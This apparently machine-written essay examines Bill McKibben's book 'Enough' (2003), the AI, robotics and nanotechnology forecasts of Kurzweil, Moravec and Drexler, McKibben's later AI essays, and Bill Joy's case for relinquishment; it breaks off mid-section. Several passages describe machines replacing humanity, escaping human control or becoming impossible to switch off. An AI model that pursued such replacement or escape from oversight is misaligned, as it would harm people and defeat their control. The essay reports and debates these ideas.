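# Bill McKibben on AI, Robotics and Nanotechnology in "Enough" (2003)

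## The book and the forecasts it answers

*Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* is a book by the American writer Bill McKibben, published by Times Books in April 2003. McKibben was already known for *The End of Nature* (1989), one of the first books to warn general readers about global warming, and he later helped found the climate campaign 350.org.

In *Enough*, McKibben argues that people should stop short of technologies that would remake human beings. He discusses genetic engineering, robotics (which here includes artificial intelligence) and nanotechnology, the building of machines measured in billionths of a metre. According to the summary on McKibben's own page for the book, each of the three threatens to carry humanity "past a point of no return" and into a "post-human future". Posthuman beings would be so altered by technology, or so merged with machines, that they would no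 longer count as human in the present sense. McKibben thinks a society can decide that it has grown powerful enough and go no further. His main objection is that the technologies would drain human life of meaning even if they worked exactly as their makers hope.

In *Enough*, McKibben gives less space to robotics and nanotechnology than to his main target, germline engineering, which means genetic changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that pass to later generations. Osha Gray Davidson's Los Angeles Times review, reprinted in part on Macmillan's page for the book, gave the subject as genetic engineering "and, to a lesser extent, robotics and nanotechnology". The British edition is subtitled *Genetic Engineering and the End of Human Nature*, and libraries shelve the book with genetics.

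McKibben brings robots into the argument partly to make genetic enhancement look pointless. In a passage quoted in Gunning's (2003) review of *Enough*, McKibben imagines genetic engineers adding IQ and memory to people while roboticists make sure that machines will surpass those people anyway, and nanotechnologists make it possible to satisfy every want at the push of a button. He then asks, "What, in other words, are we being enhanced for?"

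For that question to bite, the machines have to be coming. McKibben went for his evidence to the people who were building or promoting them: according to Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Enough*, he had talked to them, heard them lecture and read their books. Three forecasters matter most here. Ray Kurzweil is an inventor, Hans Moravec a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Eric Drexler the engineer who made nanotechnology a popular idea. (Bill Joy, the computer scientist whose alarmed essay of 2000 also fed into *Enough*, had drawn on the same three.)

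### Accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecasts were easy to mock but harder to dismiss, because he had invented the first machines that read print aloud to blind people. Even *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay hostile to nearly everything he hoped for, conceded that neither he nor Moravec was a mere crank. He made his case at length in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and more briefly in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001).

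Kurzweil argued that the pace of change keeps rising because each generation of tools helps to build the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. He complained that most people instead picture the future by assuming the present pace will continue. He estimated that the pace doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would hold about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001.

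Kurzweil's best evidence came from computers. He plotted 49 calculating machines, from the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census onward, by how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He accepted that any single technique follows an S-curve, with growth that is slow, then steep, then flat as it reaches a limit, as happens with rabbits that run out of grass. But by his count computing had already gone through four changes of technique without its growth slowing. He expected circuits built in three dimensions to take over when flat silicon chips could shrink no further, which he thought would happen no later than 2019.

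The mathematics is short. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives an ordinary exponential. He added that spending on computing also rises exponentially, and this drives up the growth rate too, so the result is a double exponential. The curve he fitted to the historical machines is:

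calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The curve reaches that figure in 2023 and the figure for ten billion brains in 2049. An error in the curve would matter much more than an error in the brain estimate, since a tenfold error in the estimate shifts the first date by only about three years. Kurzweil also assumed a hundredfold discount for the years after 2000, on the ground that brain-like calculations cost less than ordinary ones.

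The dates in the 1999 book are close to these. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critic's blog post, quotes the book's prediction that a $4,000 machine (in 1999 dollars) would have the computing power of a brain by 2019. The date for human-level intelligence was 2029, according to Kurzweil's publisher.

The ten years between the two dates leave time to develop the software, because Kurzweil never claimed that computing power alone would be enough. He wanted to copy the brain's design. Researchers could start by cutting a frozen brain into very thin slices and recording every neuron and connection in each. He thought that by 2030 they could scan a living brain from inside by sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through its capillaries.

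Kurzweil's 1999 book also predicted that most people would have neural implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory and creativity, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*. This merger of people and machines gives Kurzweil's future its cheerful tone. He expected most of civilisation's intelligence to end up outside biology, but he still called that civilisation human, because it would have grown out of human beings and many of them would by then be part of it.

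Kurzweil called the turning point the Singularity, a period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. He traced the word to a remark the mathematician John von Neumann made in the 1950s and to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose paper at a 1993 NASA symposium described the runaway process that smarter-than-human entities would set off. Kurzweil held that growth rates would stay finite, and that the change would look like a break in history only to people with unimproved brains.

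Kurzweil's large book, *The Singularity Is Near*, came out in 2005, two years after *Enough*, but his argument was circulating well before that. In February 2001 Molloy (2001) posted the essay to a mailing list under the title "The Singularity is Near: A Book Précis". McKibben's web summary mentions the "post-human future" but not a Singularity. *Enough* does include the idea of accelerating growth, however. The Texas Observer's review, *The End of Genetic Innocence*, quotes McKibben placing his own generation at the brief moment when technological growth "starts to really matter", "when it spikes".

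### Minds from the retina up

Moravec also relied on falling computer prices, but he estimated the brain's computing power differently. In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), he asked how much computing it takes to do the job of a known piece of nerve tissue. He started with the retina because biologists understand its circuits fairly well and roboticists had already written programs for the same task.

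The retina detects edges and movement in about a million patches of the visual image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, according to Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called this scaling from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

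Moravec's forecast changed between the two books. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that for *Mind Children* he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by counting neurons, got 10 trillion operations a second, and expected a $10,000 computer of that power by 2020 or 2030. For *Robot* he scaled by volume instead, which raised the requirement tenfold. Computing costs had meanwhile fallen faster than before, and he now expected a $1,000 machine by about 2030.

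Moravec's one outside check on his estimate of the human brain's computing power came from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special-purpose chips that matched roughly a thirtieth of that power. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because nobody had measured that fraction.

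Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times higher than Moravec's. Moravec explained the difference on a panel with Kurzweil and Joy, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. Imitating every neuron takes a lot of computation, whereas he counted only what the most efficient code would need to do the work of a few hundred neurons. At the computing prices both men foresaw, the difference shifts their forecasts by only several years.

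Moravec expected robots to reach the human level by retracing the evolution of animals, not by copying a brain, and each generation would have to succeed commercially. The first, which he hoped to see by 2010, would have the brainpower of a lizard and run fixed programs for simple chores. Mouse-like machines would follow and learn from reward and punishment. The next generation would be monkey-like and rehearse an action in simulation before trying it, and the last would reason as people do. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, allowed about a decade for each generation, with the last arriving between 2030 and 2040. *Robot* gives much the same forecast, with machines at the human level by 2040 and beyond it by 2050.

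Moravec's calm about what would come next startled readers. *Mind Children* describes a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change" and its own artificial offspring have taken over. He argued, roughly, that much of what people pass on to their descendants already travels outside the genes, in books, habits and computers, and that once machines can maintain and improve themselves, culture will no longer need human bodies to carry it. Parents expect their children to replace them and hope the children will do better, and he considered machines that have learned human skills and values to be children in the sense that counts. He concluded that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

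Moravec did plan for humans to retire comfortably, on pensions funded by taxes on robot-run companies, with the retirement age gradually falling toward birth. Tame superintelligences would look after people "for a while", though he thought the future belonged to the wild ones. A 1999 review of *Robot* in *The Futurist* noted his musing that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets.

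The weak point is Moravec's description of the machines as "children". Parents can take comfort in their successors because they know roughly what their children will love and want. The New Atlantis objected that nobody can know this about the machines, whose idea of a good world might have nothing to do with any human one.

### Building with atoms

The oldest of these forecasts, Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), starts from chemistry. Manufacturing, from chipping flint to etching silicon, has always moved atoms in bulk, while living cells work more precisely, with individual molecules. A ribosome, which makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the right order. An enzyme grabs small molecules and holds them together until they bond.

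Drexler proposed to combine the two abilities in assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom and could build copies of themselves. A programmable assembler would grip a large molecule, bring a small reactive one to exactly the right spot, let the two bond, and repeat the step until the object was finished. The first assemblers would be made of protein, because genetic engineers could already get bacteria to make proteins to order. Since protein breaks down when hot and stops working when dry, these machines would then build tougher successors out of ceramic, metal or diamond.

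An assembler that can put atoms into almost any stable arrangement can also build another assembler. "Probably the first thing you'd build would be more assemblers," McKibben writes in a passage quoted in Semiconductor Digest's *McKibben misses opportunity by focusing on nonexistent 'bots'*.

Self-replication would also create the predicted abundance. If an assembler took an hour to copy itself, and every copy did the same, one machine would become nearly 17 million within a day. The price of goods would no longer include labour and would mostly reflect raw materials, energy and design. Drexler expected computers the size of a bacterium and diamond fibres fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium. Marvin Minsky, the artificial intelligence pioneer who wrote the foreword, looked forward to devices that would enter living cells, repair them and reverse the damage of age.

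Drexler answered most physical objections by pointing out that cells already overcome the same problems. Heat shakes molecules about, yet some cells copy DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion steps, because they proofread. He argued that evolution never produced an assembler because living things, unlike factories, could not shut down for retooling. Cells are strong evidence that molecular machines are possible, since they contain them, but weaker evidence for the assembler. A ribosome works with a small set of parts, whereas Drexler's machine would have to handle almost anything. He expected results within ten to fifty years, between 1996 and 2036.

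He saw danger as well as promise in the technology. "With assemblers, we will be able to remake our world or destroy it," he wrote in the first chapter. In a later chapter on the dangers of replicators, he warned that tough artificial bacteria could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes this warning. The imagined accident, in which self-copying assemblers spread unchecked and consume living things, is popularly called *grey goo*.

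McKibben retells this scenario in *Enough*. According to Bazilchuk's *Manipulating mankind* (2003), in his version tiny robots that run on plant matter either malfunction or escape with the help of terrorists, and eat every plant on Earth. The scenario, one of the most lurid in the book, came from nanotechnology's leading advocate, who had published it in the hope that people would prepare.

### Where the forecasters part

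All three men thought the technology was coming more or less regardless of what anyone wanted. Moravec said intelligent machines were inevitable in the near term, barring cataclysms. Kurzweil pointed out that his curves were smooth even though thousands of quarrelling inventors and companies had produced them. Drexler was slightly more careful, writing that the race would go on barring worldwide destruction "or worldwide controls". McKibben badly needs that second exception, because it allows that people could choose to stop the race.

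The forecasts also depend on one another to different degrees. Kurzweil's plan for scanning a living brain needs robots on something like Drexler's scale, so problems with nanotechnology would also hinder his preferred route to machine intelligence. Moravec's robots need only customers and cheaper computers, not nanotechnology or a map of the brain.

The larger disagreement among Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler is over who will be around afterwards. Kurzweil expected people to turn gradually into something faster and cleverer, which he still counted as "we". He admitted that progress would "literally get out of our control", but trusted that superhuman intelligences would seem like servants to whoever stayed biological. Moravec expected people to grow old and hand over to robots. He saw clearly that robots could push people out of existence, and was not much alarmed. Drexler also expected minds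 in machines and rebuilt bodies, but much of his book concerns what human beings could do with the new tools, and he worried most about whether they would survive getting them.

This makes McKibben's task harder, because no single objection works against all three forecasters. He can object to Moravec's forecast on the grounds that machines would replace people, but Kurzweil can reply that nobody is being replaced. Drexler himself warned about runaway replicators in 1986, so that warning would not be new to him.

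## McKibben's argument that success would cost human life its meaning

McKibben answers all three forecasters by assuming that they are right. In *More Than Enough*, a May 2003 article for The Ecologist, he asks readers to suppose that nanotechnology works as its promoters hope and that safeguards keep it under control. He calls this "both the best-case scenario and the worst-case scenario". The reviewer for PopMatters says McKibben takes the same approach in *Enough*, where he goes through the possible catastrophes and then asks what would happen if there were none.

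"Human meaning is produced by human effort," McKibben writes. He argues that assemblers and intelligent machines would strip life of meaning by making that effort unnecessary. Because people cannot live without meaning, he concludes, they must either rein in such technologies or "bow off the stage".

McKibben accepts some labour-saving machines. He says that inventions through the Industrial Revolution gave people new ways to do the work of survival, whereas nanotechnology would abolish that work. In a passage of *Enough* that appears in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Please, sir, could I have less?'*, he writes that the West, "where few of us work ourselves to the bone", already has "ease enough". So he has to hold that saving labour was good for people up to some point, but that saving all of it would ruin them. The article does not specify how much necessary work a life requires.

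If McKibben's argument is right, no safety measure can answer it, because a perfectly safe assembler would do just as much harm to the meaning of human life. Drexler worried about whether people would survive the arrival of assemblers, while McKibben asks what they would do with their lives if they did.

McKibben supports his claim that effort would become unnecessary mostly by quoting people who look forward to that change. Kurzweil says that nanotechnology will "solve humanity's material needs". Drexler says that the nearest comparison is the Industrial Revolution, and that even this "somehow doesn't seem adequate". Ian Pearson, British Telecom's official futurist, predicts that people will have "fewer and fewer attributes to sell" but could all enjoy a better life "without having to work".

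Quoting the forecasters is a clever tactic, since they can hardly complain that McKibben exaggerates what they promise. But the quotations are not enough to support his argument. Kurzweil is talking about material goods and Drexler about the size of the change. Only Pearson mentions work, and he promises that nobody will have to do it, which leaves people free to work if they like.

McKibben also quotes the forecasters to show what they think of human beings. The Ecologist article accuses nanotechnology's promoters of looking forward to the disappearance of humans "with ill-disguised glee", and Moravec's remarks in the book support the charge. According to Oregon State University's *Discussion Questions for McKibben Introduction, Chapters 1 and 2*, the book groups Moravec with Kurzweil and another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, as men who promise a replacement for humanity. George Gessert's review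 of *Enough* for Leonardo Digital Reviews includes one of the remarks McKibben took from Moravec. Moravec, thinking of an Isaac Asimov story about an android that wants to be human, asked why anyone would want "to become a man when you're something better to begin with". He compared it to a human wishing to be an ape, with more hair, a stoop and a shorter life.

Gessert thinks McKibben uses such quotations to suggest that a hatred of life drives much of the new technology. That may be true of some inventors, but it isn't evidence that their inventions would make anyone's life meaningless, because someone who despises humanity can still build something useful.

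### Potatoes and needlework

McKibben's main example of a meaningful life is a neighbour who grows organic potatoes at Golden Russet Farms. The man spends all year working out when to plant, water and pick. McKibben writes that he is not rich but is "powerfully engaged", and thinks he is deeply happy.

McKibben contrasts him with a machine that takes in dirt at one end and delivers a steak at the other. He also quotes a cheerful essay from the website Nanozine about copying a potato. A computer would record the potato's structure as machines took it apart atom by atom. Someone could then broadcast the data to a moon of Jupiter, where a few trillion assemblers would build an identical potato from carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and other elements.

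The grower could still plant, water and pick in a world with such machines, but he would lose his customers, his income and the knowledge that somebody needs his potatoes. If he farms because he enjoys working out how to grow a good crop, he would lose little of what he likes, but if he enjoys feeding people, he would lose the best part. McKibben stresses the farmer's engagement in the work, which weakens his argument because that is the part most likely to survive. One contented farmer is also weak evidence about the work of survival in general, since most people who have done it had little choice.

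The promoters said people would fill their days with hobbies. McKibben found the details in Tom McKendree's chapter on "nanotech hobbies" in a book from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Model railway enthusiasts could build a tiny working copy of the entire US railroad network. Needleworkers could buy cloth with a printed pattern that faded as they sewed each stitch, or cloth that sounded a gentle alarm when they made a mistake. Thrill-seekers could fight hand to hand with medieval weapons and survive wounds that would be fatal today, because future medicine would heal them.

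McKibben makes fun of this, and the needlework example deserves it. McKendree wants to keep the calm that comes from stitching while getting rid of its "petty annoyances", but the calm may not last without them. The other two examples don't fit McKibben's complaint so well, because in them the technology gives people harder things to do. A model of every railway line in America is a much bigger project than a loop of track in the basement, and a sword fight is more strenuous than what most people do on weekends.

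### Effort that nobody needs

McKibben's claim about effort is too strong if it means that nothing else gives life meaning, since people also find meaning in love, in worship and in looking at things. He seems to agree. According to Russell Moore's *Enough Is Not Enough*, the book ends with McKibben jogging past his neighbours' homes at night and reflecting that the world, though neither perfect nor fair, is enough. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly also took from the book that people can find great meaning in restraint. But someone who owned a magic box that produced anything on demand would have far more occasions for restraint than a potato farmer has.

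A weaker version of the claim, that effort is one of the main sources of meaning and most people would miss it badly, is much more believable. Even so, people could still choose to make an effort after machines made it unnecessary, so McKibben also has to show that effort loses its value when nobody needs the result.

McKibben's own running suggests the opposite. "Sometimes we have to manufacture it by running marathons," he writes of meaning in The Ecologist, as if this were a sad sign that meaning is scarce. Yet *Enough* opens with a marathon he ran, and he describes it without sadness. *Too Clever Too Fast Too Happy* (McKibben, 2003), a Guardian article that begins with the same sentence as the book, describes the race, which took place in Ottawa. He had trained for months to finish in three hours and 20 minutes, fast enough to get a 41-year-old into the Boston marathon, and he calls the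 goal "arbitrary". By mile 23 his training could help him no further and the race had become mostly a test of will, the point where, in a phrase Salon (2003) quotes from him, you "find out what you're really made of".

McKibben chose to run to the finish, though nobody needed him to and a car would have been faster. In *Long Distance*, Kornbluth (2004) describes how he also spent a year on a 600-hour training programme for cross-country ski races he knew he wouldn't win. He has made fun of this habit, writing "I consume inconvenience" in a line quoted in The Nation's *Bill McKibben*, and he admitted that it fed his sense of superiority. Because he gets so much out of needless exertion, his own experience is weak evidence that abundance would make exertion pointless. Salon's reviewer called his outlook "somewhat Type-A", so he may also overrate how much exertion other people need.

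The marathon example works much better against genetic engineering than against assemblers. A runner whose parents had bought her endurance before she was born might reach mile 23 and find out only what a company had put into her. In the excerpt from *Enough* on McKibben's website, an engineered sixteen-year-old girl cannot tell whether she is happy because she is falling in love or because an artificial chromosome is raising her serotonin. Genetic engineering changes the person who makes the effort, whereas an assembler changes only what other people need from her, so McKibben cannot extend the argument from genes to machines without further support.

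He does have a good reply, which is that other people depend on the potato grower but not on the marathon runner. If the grower stops, somebody has to find potatoes elsewhere, but nobody else is worse off if a runner drops out at mile 23. With assemblers everywhere, nobody would depend on anyone else for material goods. A marathon may be a fine thing in a life that also contains obligations, but it is less clear that such pursuits would be enough without them.

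McKibben could add that few people choose the hard way when an easy one is available. The PopMatters reviewer remarked that the leatherwork and bad poetry left for a jobless humanity are mostly things "we can do now and don't want to". A determined minority could not opt out either. McKibben writes of television that someone who keeps the set in the closet will "still live in a TV society", a line that Moore quotes with approval.

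This reply suggests that the loss would be real but smaller than McKibben claims. People with assemblers would still need one another, because a baby or a friend in trouble wants more from others than food. Intelligent machines are the greater threat, because they might provide company and care as well. Even then, McKibben would have shown only that one important source of meaning was disappearing, whereas he claims in The Ecologist that advanced nanotechnology is too powerful for meaning to exist alongside it.

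### Immortal minds and baptised robots

*Enough* treats living forever as the extreme case of abundance. The novelist Margaret Atwood, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in June 2003, thought that all the enhancements in it were converging on immortality. McKibben acknowledges that objecting to eternal life is "a little like arguing against ice cream", so he asks what the immortals would do all day. They would ponder where the universe came from, why there is something rather than nothing, and what conscious existence means. "Not to be impolite," he writes, "but for this we trade our humanity?"

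Oregon State University's questions connect the passage to Lee Silver, the Princeton biologist who imagined humanity splitting into several engineered species. On the page before the passage, McKibben quotes Mark Alan Walker, who wanted people to create a race more intelligent than themselves in the hope that it would find the answers. McKibben's criticism therefore extends beyond Kurzweil and Moravec, though the same question applies to Kurzweil's hopes for intelligence beyond biology.

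Atwood enjoyed the joke and compared the immortals' existence to "a tedious first-year philosophy seminar". She also worried that endless life would end storytelling, because stories need endings. The joke depends on finding philosophy dull, however. Working out why anything exists is about as hard as a task can be, and McKibben himself holds that meaning comes from hard tasks. His argument is stronger if he is asking the forecasters to name their purpose, because they describe at length what future minds will be able to do but say much less about what would be worth doing.

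According to Moore, McKibben wonders whether people will one day debate baptising a robot with artificial intelligence. Moore, an evangelical Christian who expected to disagree with the book but found himself saying "Amen", opposes baptising robots. Atwood asks more mischievously whether machines that resemble people closely enough might have whatever merits baptism, and why we shouldn't call that a soul.

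McKibben worries more about people staying away from church than about robots in it. In a passage Moore quotes, he asks whom anyone would worship "if your daily bread came from a magic nanobox", and predicts that religion would wither "like all other meanings". His argument here rests on dependence rather than effort. People who pray for their daily bread are asking for a gift, which expresses their dependence on something they do not control, and the nanobox would end that dependence. This may be the better version of McKibben's case, since it explains that running marathons would not be enough because a runner chooses her own limits and can stop whenever she likes.

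Moore still thinks it falls short. He points out that loneliness and the fear of death are much older than nanotechnology, and that stopping where we are would cure neither. Like the utopians, he also denies that the present world is enough, but he looks to God for the remedy.

### The argument in 2026

McKibben later applied the same argument to AI. In his book *Falter* (2019), he ranked AI with climate change and human genetic engineering as threats to humanity. Speaking about the book in Scientific American's *Environmental Thinker Bill McKibben Sounds Warning on Technology*, he set the disaster scenarios aside, much as he had in 2003. He said that even if AI worked as intended, the result would be "the supplanting of human beings as the measure of meaning".

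McKibben (2026) made the case again in *A human environmentalism*, an essay for his newsletter dated 6 October 2026, when readers no longer had to imagine the machines. He describes AI's "attack, for lack of a better word, on meaning". He says human beings have been "defined by our limitations, and our struggles against them", and that removing the limitations would be a tragic mistake. Common Dreams ran the essay the next day under the title *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning*.

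McKibben now begins with the dangers of AI: data centres that pollute air and water and use up clean electricity, the threat to jobs, and the chance that AI will kill most or all of humanity. He thinks these are good enough reasons to "pull the plug", so far as anyone still can. He turns to meaning only after this, comparing the concern to his grief in *The End of Nature* over the loss of wild places. That grief was never the main reason to fight climate change, he says, but it accounts for "a sadness beneath the fear". He also makes a milder claim than before, that AI takes "much of the meaning" out of being human. A reader who rejects the argument about meaning could still accept his case against AI, whereas the 2003 article contained little besides that argument.

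His examples have also moved away from survival. He picks what he calls the most trivial one he can think of, chatbots that produce imitation New Yorker cartoons and add the signatures of real cartoonists. He cheerfully admits that the world would get by without cartoons. Jason Adam Katzenstein, one of the magazine's cartoonists, complained that the purpose was to make people like him obsolete because they "cost money and take time". McKibben, who used to work at the magazine, agrees but is sadder about losing a "delightful" corner of human activity to something that isn't human.

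In 2003 McKibben treated unnecessary effort of this kind as a stopgap that people manufacture when real meaning runs short. He now values it for its own sake and thinks that machines threaten it directly. "The point is the doing," he writes, explaining why he turns down software that offers to compose his letters. But anyone can turn down such software and keep writing their own letters. Cartoonists can also keep drawing, although fewer of them may earn a living that way. People still play chess, even though computers have beaten the best players since Deep Blue.

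Mathematics is a harder case for McKibben's critics. He quotes a joint letter in which leading mathematicians protest against the way AI is being used on their field's problems. Years of training used to produce both answers and people who understood them and could ask new questions. An AI system that goes straight to the answer doesn't produce those people. A Scientific American reporter heard much the same anxiety at the mathematicians' 2026 congress in Philadelphia, where the unspoken question was how to "preserve what you love doing most" once a machine does it better.

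A theorem can be proved for the first time only once, whereas anyone can run the Ottawa marathon again next year. When a machine finds that first proof, people who had hoped to find it themselves lose the chance, and no amount of willpower will bring it back. They can still work through the proof and understand it, as students do with theorems that are centuries old. The mathematicians seem to have this in mind when they ask how to ensure that "we do not lose sight of what that work was meant to achieve".

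## Bill Joy's essay and the dispute over relinquishment

McKibben's complaint about lost meaning matters little if nobody can stop people from building the machines. Three years before *Enough*, Bill Joy argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that people could stop and should. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and he had written software that much of the computer industry relied on. His essay appeared in the April issue of Wired, a magazine better known for its enthusiasm about new technology.

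### From a hotel bar to relinquishment

Joy said he first became alarmed in the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them, and Searle was replying that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

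One passage in Kurzweil's book troubled Joy more than the rest. Its writer imagined people handing over one decision after another because machines decide better, until switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If a small elite kept control instead, it might find everybody else useless. Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane, but he saw "some merit in the reasoning" and felt he had to confront it.

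Joy then read Moravec's *Robot*, which compares people to South America's marsupials. Most of them died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly better-equipped mammals from the north. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* reassured Joy when he read it in the 1980s, because he thought that if assemblers were going to solve everything, he didn't need to stay up all night solving problems himself. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. But in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.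 He now considered the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years". This was a lot to infer from progress in molecular circuits, since a molecule that switches a current on and off cannot build anything.

Joy worried more about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) than about nuclear weapons because GNR products might copy themselves. A single replicator could become billions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to make a GNR weapon, so a small group or even one furious person could do it. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, but companies were now pursuing GNR for profit, with "no plan, no control, no brakes".

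Joy considered two ways out, moving into space and building defences, and rejected both. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere, as human immune systems sometimes attack the body. He said that shields against robots and engineered organisms faced similar difficulties and would take too long to build.

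Joy concluded that the only remaining option was relinquishment, by which he meant not developing the most dangerous technologies, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His argument depends on how thoroughly he ruled out the alternatives, and he dealt with defences in a few paragraphs. He also never said exactly which research should stop. He hoped people would work that out once they had agreed on what they wanted.

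Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. According to Joy, the Americans realised that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so their own research would end up arming their enemies. Treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

The 1972 biological weapons treaty is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Joy wanted a verification regime for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, yet the treaty has never had inspectors. He admitted that checking would be harder for GNR than for nuclear work, because the same laboratory might serve both commerce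 and war, and that people would resist the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues.

### Catastrophe or safe success

McKibben cites Joy in *Enough*, and Joy endorsed the book. Joy had already treated the ideas of Kurzweil, Moravec and Drexler as parts of one danger, and McKibben groups their three fields together. But McKibben had also consulted the forecasters directly, so it is hard to say how much of the grouping he owes to Joy.

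Joy and McKibben appeared with Kurzweil at Washington National Cathedral on 19 November 2001, on a panel that also included the theologian Anne Foerst. An audience member wrote up what he called "hurried notes" as *Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century* (2002). The notes paraphrase the speakers but are consistent with what they published. In the notes, Joy warns of catastrophe and doubts that technology can save people from technology. McKibben argues that the present breaks with all earlier development, and that what makes people human is their ability to choose not to do something they can do.

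Joy's argument would be much weaker if somebody built a reliable defence against the dangers he describes. McKibben's would be just as strong, because he objects to the loss of meaning even when nothing goes wrong. His case is therefore harder to refute, but it is also harder to turn into law, since people might let inspectors into every laboratory to prevent their own extinction, while few would do so to keep farming meaningful.

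Joy's grounds partly overlap with McKibben's. Joy also doubted that a person copied into a machine would still be human, and he wrote that people need "meaningful challenges" to be happy. He quoted Thoreau on being rich in proportion to the things one can afford to let alone, an idea that would suit *Enough*. But in his essay these points are afterthoughts to the danger of extinction.

### Guns, ships and buggies

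McKibben looked further back than Joy for proof that people can say no to a technology. He cited the atomic bomb, Japan's rejection of guns, China's abandonment of sea power, and the Amish.

No country has used an atomic bomb in war since August 1945, but nine countries have the bomb, so this is restraint in using a technology, whereas McKibben wants people not to develop one. Joy saw the same history as a failure. The physicists at Los Alamos kept working after Germany surrendered, a plan to put nuclear work under international control failed at the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. South Africa is a better example for McKibben, since it built six bombs and took them apart around 1990.

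Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ended the civil wars in the early 1600s, then strictly controlled gun-making. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin wrote that Japan went back to the sword for more than two centuries. But historians of Japan, including David Howell, have since written that lords kept guns in their armouries and villagers owned a great many, largely to keep boar and deer off the crops. Japan had stopped fighting wars, so it had little reason to build better guns. It began to rearm quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

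The Chinese example is also a weaker precedent for relinquishment than it first appears. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven huge fleets as far as East Africa, after which the Ming court ended the voyages and let its ocean-going fleet decay. Historians usually attribute this to the cost of the voyages, the Mongol threat in the north and rivalries at court, rather than to a judgement that ships were dangerous. Even after the state voyages ended, Chinese merchants kept sailing abroad illegally until the court legalised much of the trade in 1567.

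Both of these cases also had an autocrat in charge, which makes them awkward precedents for a democracy. The Amish have no such ruler, and each local congregation considers whether a new device would weaken the community. Many allow a telephone in a shed but not in the house, or riding in a car but not owning one. They have kept this up for more than a century. They are the best of McKibben's examples, because they judge a useful technology by what it would do to their lives, as he recommends. But they decide only for themselves, and they live among neighbours who go on inventing. By McKibben's own argument about television, opting out in this way isn't enough.

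### The case against giving things up

McKibben might have found a more useful precedent in Brown and Duguid's essay *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accused Joy of tunnel vision, saying he looked at where a technology was heading and forgot the courts, customers, regulators and protesters who would get in its way. They recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that families would soon run their homes on uranium and travel by nuclear rocket, and who dismissed the remaining problems as "difficulties of detail".

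Their strongest example is genetically modified food. It looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years European regulators had put up barriers, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million by licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up in other people's grain.

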